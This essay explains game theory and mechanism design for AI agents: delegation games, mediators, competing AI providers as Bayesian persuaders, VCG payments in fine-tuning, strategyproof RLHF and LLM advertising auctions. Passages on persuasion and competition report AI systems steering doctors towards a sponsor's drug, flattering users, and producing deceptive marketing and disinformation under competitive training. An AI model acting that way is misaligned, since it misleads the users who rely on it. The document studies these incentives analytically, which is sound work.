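Misreporting is deliberate, but an agent can also fail its principal by accident, or serve its principal well but work badly with other agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes these two kinds of failure. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The cars score routes by speed and comfort, while the passengers have their own preferences.

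| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach road | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach road | Beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first car shared its passenger's preferences, it would take the beach road, and the passengers would get 4 and 6. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, in which an agent fails to serve its own principal, from problems of cooperation, in which agents fail to work well together. Both can result from poor alignment, when preferences differ, or from poor capabilities, when agents pursue their preferences badly.

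Solving the control problem alone provably guarantees very little. Even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and always plays a best response, the only equilibrium can leave the principals with almost none of the payoff they could have had. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each principal gets 99 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 100 and the other gets 0. Both agents defect in equilibrium, so each principal gets 1 instead of 99.

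Having agents whose preferences are also similar to each other may not help much. Suppose two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. If they name the same number, each receives that number. The agents' interests almost coincide, since both want the lower number to be high. But each gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can approach the maximum even as the agents' preferences become nearly identical.

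Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the gap between the best average payoff the principals could get and what they actually get. In words, it is

loss ≤ cost of misaligned agents + cost of agents' individual mistakes + cost of failing to cooperate + remainder

The remainder disappears if the agents give each principal's interests the right relative weight. If the agents are fully faithful and capable, both individually and together, no principal can do better without another doing worse. In randomly generated games, the principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Capabilities were harder to estimate than alignment because an observer may never see the results that better agents would have achieved.

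An agent that is perfectly faithful to its user can therefore still leave all users worse off. Obeying instructions doesn't prevent this either. The managers with sales bonuses did exactly what their owners asked, and each owner earned 448 less than under plain Cournot competition. Comparing those managers' objectives with their owners' profit would show misalignment, although the owners chose those objectives. The loss came from principals responding to each other's choice of agents, which Sourbut and colleagues mostly set aside.

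### Mediating the choice of agents

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) argues that a mediator should intervene when people choose their agents, before the agents interact. In one example, two players pick agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive or a cheap model, and player 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the deal slightly more valuable but gives player 2 a larger share.

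| Choice of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Equilibrium if the mediator bans the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The ban raises the total, but player 2 loses 0.05 and so would have no reason to accept it voluntarily. Player 1 gains 0.72 and could compensate player 2 if someone enforced the payment.

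A mediator can also influence choices without banning anything. Suppose two firms' agents can negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. The firms prefer different formats, but each loses 2 if their formats don't match. If the mediator promises 8 to any firm that uses ordinary language when the other doesn't, ordinary language becomes the best choice for both. Both then use it and the mediator never has to pay, though the firms must believe that it could. The mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation.

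Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested their proposal on data from bargaining games between 13 language models. Limiting both sides to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised the total equilibrium payoff by 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for following the advice, raised it by 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers. The selection had to leave out one older Gemini model because including it created another equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. A mediator therefore needs good data on how the agents perform against each other and would have to update it as new models appear.

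People might use such a service because it binds others as well as themselves. An owner who is the only one to give up sales bonuses earns less, but an agreement that takes effect only if both owners sign is safe to accept. The mediator would have to inspect the agents' instructions, since each owner would still gain by secretly restoring the bonus. Some people may also want to bind themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which group members risk a shared loss. Handing the decision to a preset agent worked as a commitment because participants couldn't change their plans in response to what others did. The review also cites studies in which delegation led to more selfishness and cheating.

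Deciding who should run the mediator is harder. The platform where the agents meet can control which models and tools they use, but it may favour its own products. Restricting agents to one company's models might raise the users' total payoff but also shut out that company's competitors.

A regulator has less of a conflict of interest, but firms may be able to manipulate its choices. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses data from the same benchmark to model a regulator that picks the fairest bargaining rules for the available models. In one case, Alice's payoff was 0.49 and Bob's was 0.50. Alice then released a new model that would have made the existing rules less fair, so the regulator switched to different ones. Neither side used the new model under the new rules, but Alice's payoff rose to 0.52 and Bob's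 fell to 0.46.

In bargaining games with a fairness goal, this mechanism accounted for 25% of the cases in which a release helped one side and hurt the other. The share rose to 41% when the regulator could ban one model. These figures come from simulated games that assume the regulator adjusts its rules after every release, so they don't show how often firms would manage this in practice.

A mediator that serves its users well can still harm outsiders. If it persuaded both owners in the running example to drop their sales bonuses, their combined profit would rise by 896, but the price would rise from 34 to 50 and buyers would lose 1,408. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can hurt outsiders and suggest including them as players in the game. The mediator would then also serve the buyers, who would have good reason to let the owners keep paying bonuses.

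## Competition between AI providers for one user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, by Natalie Collina and colleagues (revised in February 2026), examines how consulting several AI providers can protect a user when each provider wants to influence her. This protection doesn't need a mediator to restrict which agents she can use. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, as a Stackelberg leader does, and the user sees these commitments and responds. The providers choose their commitments simultaneously, and the researchers ask how well the user does at the Nash equilibria of the game between providers.

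### Persuasion by a single provider

The model extends Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender commits to a rule for what to tell a receiver. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs by the laws of probability, and acts. Suppose drug A is right for 40 of every 100 patients and drug B for the other 60, and only an AI can identify which drug each patient needs. Without the AI, a doctor would prescribe B to everyone and be right 60 times. If the maker of drug A sponsors the AI, it can have the AI recommend A for all 40 patients who need it and for 40 of the 60 who need B. A recommendation of A is then right half the time, which is just enough for the doctor to follow it. She prescribes A to 80 patients, although she knows that only 40 need it, and is right 60 times, the same as without the AI.

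In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a user who guesses a series of yes-or-no facts with the help of a single AI that wants her to guess yes as often as possible. If the facts are independent, she does no better than she would unaided, and the AI's sponsor captures the whole benefit of its information. If the facts are correlated, she may gain, but by at most half of her unaided score.

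### Biases that cancel

The main example in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* is a doctor who can consult models from competing drug companies. Suppose the maker of drug B sponsors a model too. Each company values a correct prescription at 1, as the doctor does, and earns another 2 whenever she prescribes its drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff | Average of the companies |
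|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each company prefers its own drug whatever the patient needs. But exactly one company earns the bonus each time, so the companies' average payoff is always the doctor's payoff plus 1.

The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's. With k providers, there must be weights w₁ to w_k that are not negative and add up to 1, a constant c, and a small error ε such that

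|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here u is the user's utility and Uᵢ is provider i's. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the providers' utilities. In the table, the weights are 1/2 each, c is −1 and ε is zero. No single provider has to be close to the user, and the user doesn't have to know the weights.

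### Three guarantees

The benchmark for the user's equilibrium utility is what she would get from a single, perfectly aligned model. In the first result, she talks to all the providers and combines what she learns. If a perfectly aligned model could lead her to her best action, her utility at every Nash equilibrium is at most 2ε below the benchmark. This assumption holds, for instance, when a conversation can convey everything the model knows. It matters because a user who knows her best action takes it regardless of which provider told her, whereas her response to one provider becoming more helpful could otherwise depend on which provider it was.

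The user's gain comes from the providers' reactions to each other, not merely from consulting several models. Suppose each drug company designs its model as if the other didn't exist. Company B's model reveals nothing, because the doctor would prescribe B anyway, and company A's recommends A to 80 patients. A doctor who reads both is still right only 60 times. The researchers prove the same point with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who ignore each other. The judge learns something from the defence lawyer, but her expected utility is no higher than if she had convicted everyone.

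The second result covers a user who is less than fully rational. In each round she honestly reports her current estimate of every action's value. At the end she picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated value), a rule called quantal response. With λ = 10 and two actions worth 0.6 and 0.4, she picks the better one 88% of the time. Small differences in what she learns now change her choice only slightly, so it is enough for an aligned model to teach her roughly what each action is worth. The result also assumes that her information and the providers' are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once she has the other. Her utility is then at least

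utility with all information − 2ε − estimation error − ln(number of actions)/λ

The last term is at most 0.07 in this example, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimation error shrinks as the conversation gets longer, but so slowly that the formula requires more than 10²⁴ rounds to guarantee an error of 0.1. Real conversations may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

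In the third result, the user evaluates the models and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. The convex-hull condition is then enough to bring her utility within 2ε of the aligned benchmark, with no assumption about how much an aligned model could teach her.

In the drug company example, if the doctor uses a fully honest model, company A's average payoff per patient is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 and company B's is 2.2, for a total of 4. If she uses a model that is right less often, the total is below 4, so at least one company gets less than it would if she used an honest model. That company can gain by making its own model honest, because the doctor will switch to it. So no equilibrium leaves the doctor poorly served. When both models are honest, a company gains nothing by slanting its recommendations, because the doctor will use the other model. The general proof makes the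 same comparison using the weights w₁ to w_k, and the error ε enters twice, once for the honest outcome and once for the equilibrium.

### How well the condition fits data

The researchers tested whether a combination of models comes closer to a user's utility than any single model does. For 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, they took the user's utility from GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge as an ordinary person with common sense. The 100 providers were the same model, each given a different rewording of that prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. The researchers also tested films in the MovieLens dataset, using the average human rating as the user's utility. There the reduction was 71% with weights that added up to 1 and 75% without that restriction, but a plain average did worse than the best single provider. Prompts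 with distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of action films, gave similar results.

Another experiment used OpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion surveys from people and nine language models. On four surveys, with 50 people sampled from each, the best combination of models again fitted individuals better than the best single model did.

These tests all measure average error, while the theorems need a limit on the largest error across all actions and states. A more basic problem is that a model's film ratings or survey answers don't show what its provider wants users to do. A company whose model answers like a typical voter may still want to steer people towards its own products.

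The condition could also arise by chance, if every developer aimed at the user's utility and their errors were independent. By the paper's formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 such models would be enough for their plain average to lie within 0.1 of the user's utility for every combination of action and state, with 95% probability. Users today choose among far fewer major providers. A well-chosen weighting might need fewer models than a plain average, but the formula gives little reason to expect the condition to hold in a market of five or six.

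To study equilibria, the researchers simulated the third game using payoff tables for up to six providers. Providers took turns changing what they would tell the user until none could gain by changing again. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, as she would in any correct simulation. The more informative results are that she often did better than the guarantee, and that she usually did much better with two providers than with one. But these were small games without language models. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof that with several senders, even finding one sender's best response is NP-hard in general, so real providers may not reach an equilibrium.

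### What would break the result

The drug example depends on the doctor always prescribing something. If some patients need no drug, both companies lose their bonus whenever she correctly prescribes nothing. Their average payoff is then 1 higher when she prescribes a drug than when she doesn't, so the smallest possible ε is 1/2 and the guarantee falls from 1 to zero. More drug companies would shrink the problem, because each earns only from its own product. Adding a model from an insurer that saves 2 whenever the doctor prescribes nothing would remove it, because exactly one of the three sponsors would gain 2 whatever she decided.

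No choice of weights can remove a bias that all providers have to the same degree, and flattery may be one such bias. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three models' errors are equally large and this strongly correlated, averaging reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. This evidence concerns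 models' mistakes rather than their aims, but it undermines the argument that their misses are independent and will average out.

Coordination is less of a threat here than in the pricing experiments, as long as the condition holds exactly. Either drug company can secure its honest payoff by offering an honest model, whatever the other does. These payoffs add up to 4, the most the two can earn together, so no joint plan can make both better off, even over many periods. Side payments can change this when the companies' stakes differ. Suppose company A earns 5 instead of 2 each time the doctor prescribes its drug. The condition still holds, with weights of 2/7 for company A and 5/7 for company B. But when a patient who needs drug B gets drug A, company A gains 4 and company B loses 3, so company A can afford to pay company B to keep B's model uninformative.

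A more immediate problem is that a user may be unable to judge the models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the model was 82% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when told to flatter. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the other versions. Each participant tried only one version, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that people would choose a worse assistant and be worse off as a result. However, in experiments first reported in 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that people who received flattering advice about a personal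 conflict were more willing to use the model again and less willing to repair the relationship.

If users choose providers by how satisfied they feel, competition rewards whatever raises satisfaction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. In the model of Collina and colleagues, a provider can't gain from this kind of deception, because the user knows how each provider's AI behaves and discounts its claims.

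A provider can also change its model after the user has chosen it. Once the doctor has signed with company A, the company could quietly switch to recommending A for everyone, which would raise its average payoff from 1.8 to 2.4 for as long as she followed the advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* acknowledges that games without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents change over time. Evidence that users can check would reduce the need for commitment. According to Kamenica (2019), full commitment leads to the same outcomes as a game in which the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal.

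*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, examines another difficulty, which arises when providers serve many users with one model. Suppose there are two providers and two users, and each provider would like one user to be well informed but cares more that the other user stays uninformed. If each provider has to offer both users the same model, informing one user informs both, and there is an equilibrium in which neither provider reveals anything. If providers can tailor their models, and a version of the convex-hull condition holds for each user separately, each user gets nearly what an aligned model with the providers' common information would give her. Tailoring could help a provider manipulate a user, but it also lets a competitor make that user a better offer.

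## Mechanism design: rules that make honest reports pay

A provider that serves many users with one model has to learn what they want, and some of them may gain by misstating it. In the games so far, we took the rules as given and studied how people would play. In mechanism design, the designer first decides on an outcome and then looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for this work.

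### Types, reports and the revelation principle

Many mechanisms work with bids or votes. In a direct mechanism, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) defines it, people simply report their types, such as how much they would pay for a bridge. It is incentive compatible if, for every true type t and every false report r,

payoff from reporting t ≥ payoff from reporting r

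In the strict version, honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others report, so it is a dominant strategy. In the weaker, Bayesian version, honesty only has to be best on average, given what each person believes about the others' types and assuming the others are honest.

Real institutions rarely ask people to report their types. According to the revelation principle, a designer can still search only among incentive compatible direct mechanisms, because these can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism.

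Suppose two people bid for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. At equilibrium, each bids half their value, so someone who values the painting at 80 bids 40. Now suppose a program asks each person for their value and bids half of it for them. If someone with a value of 80 reports 60, the program bids 30. But they could have bid 30 in the original auction, and 40 was at least as good. Reporting 80 is therefore a best response, and the painting goes to the same person at the same price. The same argument works for any mechanism, because a program can always play the equilibrium strategy that fits the private information each person reports.

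The principle makes impossibility proofs much easier, since ruling out every honest direct mechanism also rules out all other mechanisms. However, it doesn't guarantee that people will play the equilibrium the designer intended. The Academy notes that many mechanisms have several equilibria, some much worse than others.

### Charging people for their effect on others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is the best-known way to make honesty a dominant strategy. It picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss that their participation causes the others. In a second-price auction, which is a special case, the winner deprives the next-highest bidder of the item and so pays the amount that person bid.

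Suppose a company has to choose between two behaviours for a chatbot, X and Y. X is worth 5 more than Y to Ana, 3 less to Ben and 1 less to Carl. A majority vote would choose Y, but the differences add up to 1, so the mechanism chooses X. Without Ana, the total would be −4 and the mechanism would choose Y. Her participation therefore leaves Ben and Carl worse off by a total of 4, so she pays 4 and is still better off by 1. Ben and Carl pay nothing because neither changes the result.

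If Ben reports −10 instead of −3, the total is −6 and Y wins. Ana and Carl together value X at 4, so Ben pays 4 for a change worth only 3 to him.

The same holds for any values. A person's payoff after the charge is

own value + others' reported value − an amount that their own report can't affect

The best outcome for that person is therefore the one that maximises their true value plus the others' reported values. An honest report makes the mechanism choose this outcome.

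The guarantee covers only people who act alone. The last two columns of the table below show how much Ben and Carl gain compared with getting X for free.

| Reports of Ana, Ben and Carl | Choice | Payment | Ben's gain | Carl's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −3, −1 (honest) | X | Ana pays 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, −10, −1 | Y | Ben pays 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5, −3, −6 | Y | Carl pays 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 5, −6, −6 | Y | Nobody pays | 3 | 1 |

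If Ben and Carl both report −6, neither one's report is decisive on its own, so they get Y for free.

The money also has to leave the group. If the company split Ana's payment of 4 equally among the three, Ben could gain by reporting −3.9. X would still win, Ana's payment would rise to 4.9, and Ben would receive a third of the increase.

### What designers have to give up

Without payments, it is much harder to get honest reports. Suppose five people rank four answers under the Borda count, which gives an answer 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last. Three people rank them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, so A beats B by 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer B reports B, C, D, A instead, A falls to 11 points and B wins. The usual way of fitting a reward model resembles the Borda count.

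Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only rule without chance or payments that makes honesty a dominant strategy is dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite. A designer who rejects dictatorship has to use chance or payments, offer only two options, assume that some rankings never occur, or accept that people will sometimes gain by lying.

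Even with payments, private information can prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the prize committee's popular summary, illustrates this with a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Neither knows how much the other values it. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the standard equilibrium, Erika usually asks for two-thirds of her value plus $250, and Peter offers two-thirds of his plus about $83. If the piano is worth $500 to her and $700 to him, she asks for $583 and he offers $550, so they miss a sale that would have benefited both.

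They trade only when Peter's value exceeds the seller's by at least $250. This loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gains, because the lost sales are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism does better on average in this example. More generally, when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, no mechanism can produce every worthwhile trade if participation is voluntary and no outsider adds money.

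Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, lists four things a designer can give up. The first is some of the trades, which often loses little value in larger markets, where one rule cancels at most the least valuable trade and uses its bids to set the price for the rest. The second is a balanced budget. Under VCG, Peter would pay $500, Erika would receive $700, and a sponsor would have to supply the missing $200. The third is voluntary participation. The fourth is honesty, as in posted-price bargaining, but this doesn't restore the lost trades. If Erika posts a price above her own value, she loses every buyer whose value lies in between. By the revelation principle, no equilibrium with dishonest reports can do better than the best honest mechanism.

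Adding people helps when they trade private goods such as pianos, but it often makes matters worse when they share a good. If everyone has to agree to fund a shared project, the chance of funding it can fall towards zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests that English villages drained their marshes much earlier than French villages partly because only the French villages required unanimity. A model tuned for many users is also a shared good, so its provider can't count on a larger user base to solve the problem.

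### Groups that exaggerate to steer a shared model

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a provider that tunes one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model representing its preferences. Training then maximises the total reported value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

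Suppose two groups have ten members each. Each member of the cautious group values a cautious answer at 1 and a joking one at 0.6. Each member of the joking group values a joking answer at 1 and a cautious one at 0.2. Before training, the model gives each kind of answer half the time, and the penalty has strength 1. If both groups report honestly, joking answers have a total value of 16 and cautious ones 12, so the trained model jokes 98% of the time. The cautious group can do better by reporting that joking answers are worth nothing to it.

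The remedy is a version of the VCG payment that takes the training penalty into account:

payment = others' best possible score without the group − others' score from the chosen model

Here the others' score is their total value minus the penalty. In the example, this gives:

| Cautious group's report | Joking answers | Cautious group's value | Joking group's value | Cautious group's payment | Cautious group's value after payment |
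|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 6.07 | 9.86 | 0.05 | 6.02 |
| Joking answers worth 0 | 12% | 9.52 | 2.95 | 6.68 | 2.84 |

Without payments, the cautious group gains 3.45 in value from the lie, and the joking group loses twice as much. Payments make honesty the cautious group's best option.

Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group that places some value on every answer but values some more than others can always gain by exaggerating. They also show that for common penalties, including the one used here, any payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy differs from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the provider measures each group's rewards with an error of at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

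Tests of the mechanism used Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters. In one test, one group valued harmlessness and another valued humour. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With payments, honesty was best in every case. The mathematics already guaranteed this apart from measurement error, so the more informative finding is that such crude lies work on real language models. However, the groups were reward models, and no people took part.

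The payments take a lot of computation, because each group's payment depends on the model that training would have produced without that group. With ten groups, the provider would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider could compare the final model with versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training. But a group's report influences those versions, so the guarantee of honesty is no longer exact. Alternatively, the provider could do a short training run without each group. This keeps the guarantee, but the provider may end up owing money to some of the groups.

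### Doing without payments

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how well a provider can do without payments, which they consider often impractical. Under existing methods, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. However, any method that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average payoff with k labellers, as they show using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

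They avoid this problem by assuming that the model's features, such as humour and length, can be adjusted independently. Their method estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature and uses the median for that feature. Suppose five labellers give humour weights of −2, −1, −1, 1 and 1. The average is −0.4, so a model trained on the average would avoid jokes. If one labeller who likes jokes claims a weight of 10, the average rises to 1.4 and that model would joke as much as possible. The median stays at −1. Because the method has to estimate the weights from limited data, honesty is only approximately the best choice for labellers.

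Exaggerated reports have little effect on the median because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If five people give jokes weights of −1, −1, −1, 5 and 5, the median is −1 and jokes are ruled out, even though the total of 7 is strongly in favour. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and judgments grow, but this can't hold if the population's preferences stay that lopsided.

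### Paying people to read carefully

Most paid annotators have little stake in how a model behaves, so a more common problem may be that they don't read the answers. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model both the effort and the honesty of people who compare pairs of answers. They want a mechanism that prevents equilibria in which annotators judge without informing themselves, makes honest reporting an equilibrium, and rewards effort. They propose Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it meets all three requirements.

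Annotators can be paid for agreeing with each other without anyone knowing the right answer, but they earn the most if they all pick whichever answer comes first. Suppose careful readers pick the better answer 80% of the time, independently of each other, and guessers do so 50% of the time. Two careful readers agree on 68% of comparisons, while a guesser and a careful reader agree on 50%. If everyone picks the first answer, they agree on 100%.

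A well-known correction takes how often two people agree on the same comparison and subtracts how often their judgments match on different comparisons. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, careful readers score 68 − 50 = 18 points, and people who always pick the first answer score 100 − 100 = 0. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Parkes, 2016) generalises this to judgments with more than two possible values. Under that mechanism, no equilibrium gives a higher score than the honest one, and strategies that avoid the effort of reading always score less.

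Paying people to agree with their peers suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) describes a mechanism that pays people when their pairwise comparisons, including comparisons of chatbot answers, agree with those of peers. Its guarantee of honest reporting holds only if each honest judgment is more likely to match a peer's than to contradict it. Someone who knows that only 30% of people share their taste doesn't meet this condition and would earn more by reporting the majority view. Such payments could therefore hide the minority preferences that a company is trying to learn.

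A simpler approach is to check some judgments against those of a trusted expert. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that random spot checks give stronger guarantees than many agreement schemes while requiring fewer expert judgments. Suppose careful reading takes effort that an annotator values at 10 cents, and the company pays $2 when a checked judgment matches the expert's. If careful reading raises the chance of a match by 30 percentage points, it adds 60 cents to the expected payment for a checked comparison. Checking one comparison in six is then enough to cover the annotator's effort.

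AI assistance can undermine this arrangement. If an assistant suggests the right judgment 95% of the time and careful reading raises accuracy only to 97%, careful reading earns the annotator an average of only 4 cents more, even if the company checks everything. The bonus would have to rise from $2 to $5 to make careful reading worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes a payment scheme with audits and a method for jointly choosing which items people should label and how often to audit them.

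Companies also collect judgments from users they don't pay. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a method that shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This filters out careless clicking, but it could also discount people who honestly prefer the weaker model's style.

### Several advertisers in one text

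Similar incentives arise when several parties want to influence one piece of text. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction for advertisers who share an advert. Each advertiser supplies a language model that writes the text it would like, along with a bid. The text grows one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word:

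1. Each advertiser's model reads the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. The auction averages these probabilities, weighting each model by its advertiser's bid.
3. It draws a token from the average, adds it to the text, calculates the payments and starts again.

*Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) gives an example in which the text so far is "Mechanism Design for". One model wants "Large" with probability 80% and "Generative" with probability 20%. A second always wants "Large", and a third always wants "Generative". If they bid 1, 2 and 2 respectively, the bid-weighted average probability of "Large" is (0.8 + 2)/5 = 56%.

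The payments can work like those in a second-price auction. If the advertiser that bid 1 had bid nothing, the probability of "Large" would have been 50%, so its bid changes the token in only 6% of cases. It pays only in those cases, and it pays the smallest bid that would have changed the token. On average, it pays about 0.03 per token.

This works because a higher bid always moves the probabilities towards those the bidder wants. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't have this property. Suppose two advertisers each want the first of three tokens half the time, but one wants the second token 40% of the time and the third 10%, while the other advertiser wants the reverse. With equal bids, the logarithmic rule gives the first token a probability of 56%. If only one of them had bid, it would have been the 50% they both want.

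In a demonstration with a fictional airline and resort, changing the relative bids gradually shifted the text from advertising one, to advertising both together, to advertising the other.

The auction assumes that advertisers submit models that honestly represent their preferences, but a distorted model could bring the output closer to what an advertiser wants. In the three-model example, the advertiser that wants "Large" 80% of the time could submit a model that always writes "Large". With the same bid, the probability of "Large" would rise from 56% to 60%, although the advertiser's second-price payment would rise too. Dütting and colleagues think that advertisers could hardly manipulate the models' complicated probabilities to their advantage. Planning such a distortion over a whole advert is harder, but an advertiser could simply tell its model to be pushier.

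*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), by Soumalias and colleagues, instead makes honest reporting of preferences a dominant strategy. Its mechanism, MOSAIC, works on complete replies and doesn't retrain the model:

1. The platform's model writes several candidate replies to a user's query.
2. Each advertiser reports how much each reply is worth to it.
3. The platform picks a reply at random, favouring those with a high total value.
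4. Each advertiser pays an amount that leaves it with its contribution to the total, provided that it was honest.

Suppose two candidate replies are equally likely before weighting, one that mentions an airline and one that mentions a resort. Being mentioned is worth 2 to the airline and 1 to the resort. If each reply's weight is e raised to its total reported value, the airline's reply has a 73% chance of being chosen. Applying the VCG principle to this random choice gives the payments below.

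| Value the airline reports | Chance of its reply | Average value to the airline | Payment | Value after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 73% | 1.46 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.91 | 1.07 | 0.83 |

The random choice keeps replies closer to the original model's than they would be if the platform always picked the reply with the highest total and charged ordinary VCG payments. With enough candidates, that alternative would choose whatever text advertisers valued most, however unlikely the original model was to write it. Under the random choice, replies approach the output of an optimally tuned model as the number of candidates grows. Staying close to the original model is also the main protection for the person who asked the question, because that person reports nothing to the auction. If the original model serves users badly, honest reports from advertisers won't correct it.

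*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) uses agreement between sources, instead of money, as the incentive when websites compete to influence an AI-written summary. The system splits a draft summary into separate claims, works out whether each source supports each claim, and gives sources higher scores for informative agreement with one another. This gives sources a reason to be accurate, as long as they don't all repeat the same error.

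### Money, motives and the choice of goal

Companies usually pay annotators for their opinions, and they can still do so when they use VCG charges. The company could give Ana, Ben and Carl 10 each and subtract the charges, because a fixed fee doesn't affect anyone's incentives. The unfairness is harder to remove, because the mechanism measures how much people care by what they would pay, and Ana's 5 may reflect a high income instead of a strong need. Payments are easier to justify between advertisers or the departments of one company than between citizens who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

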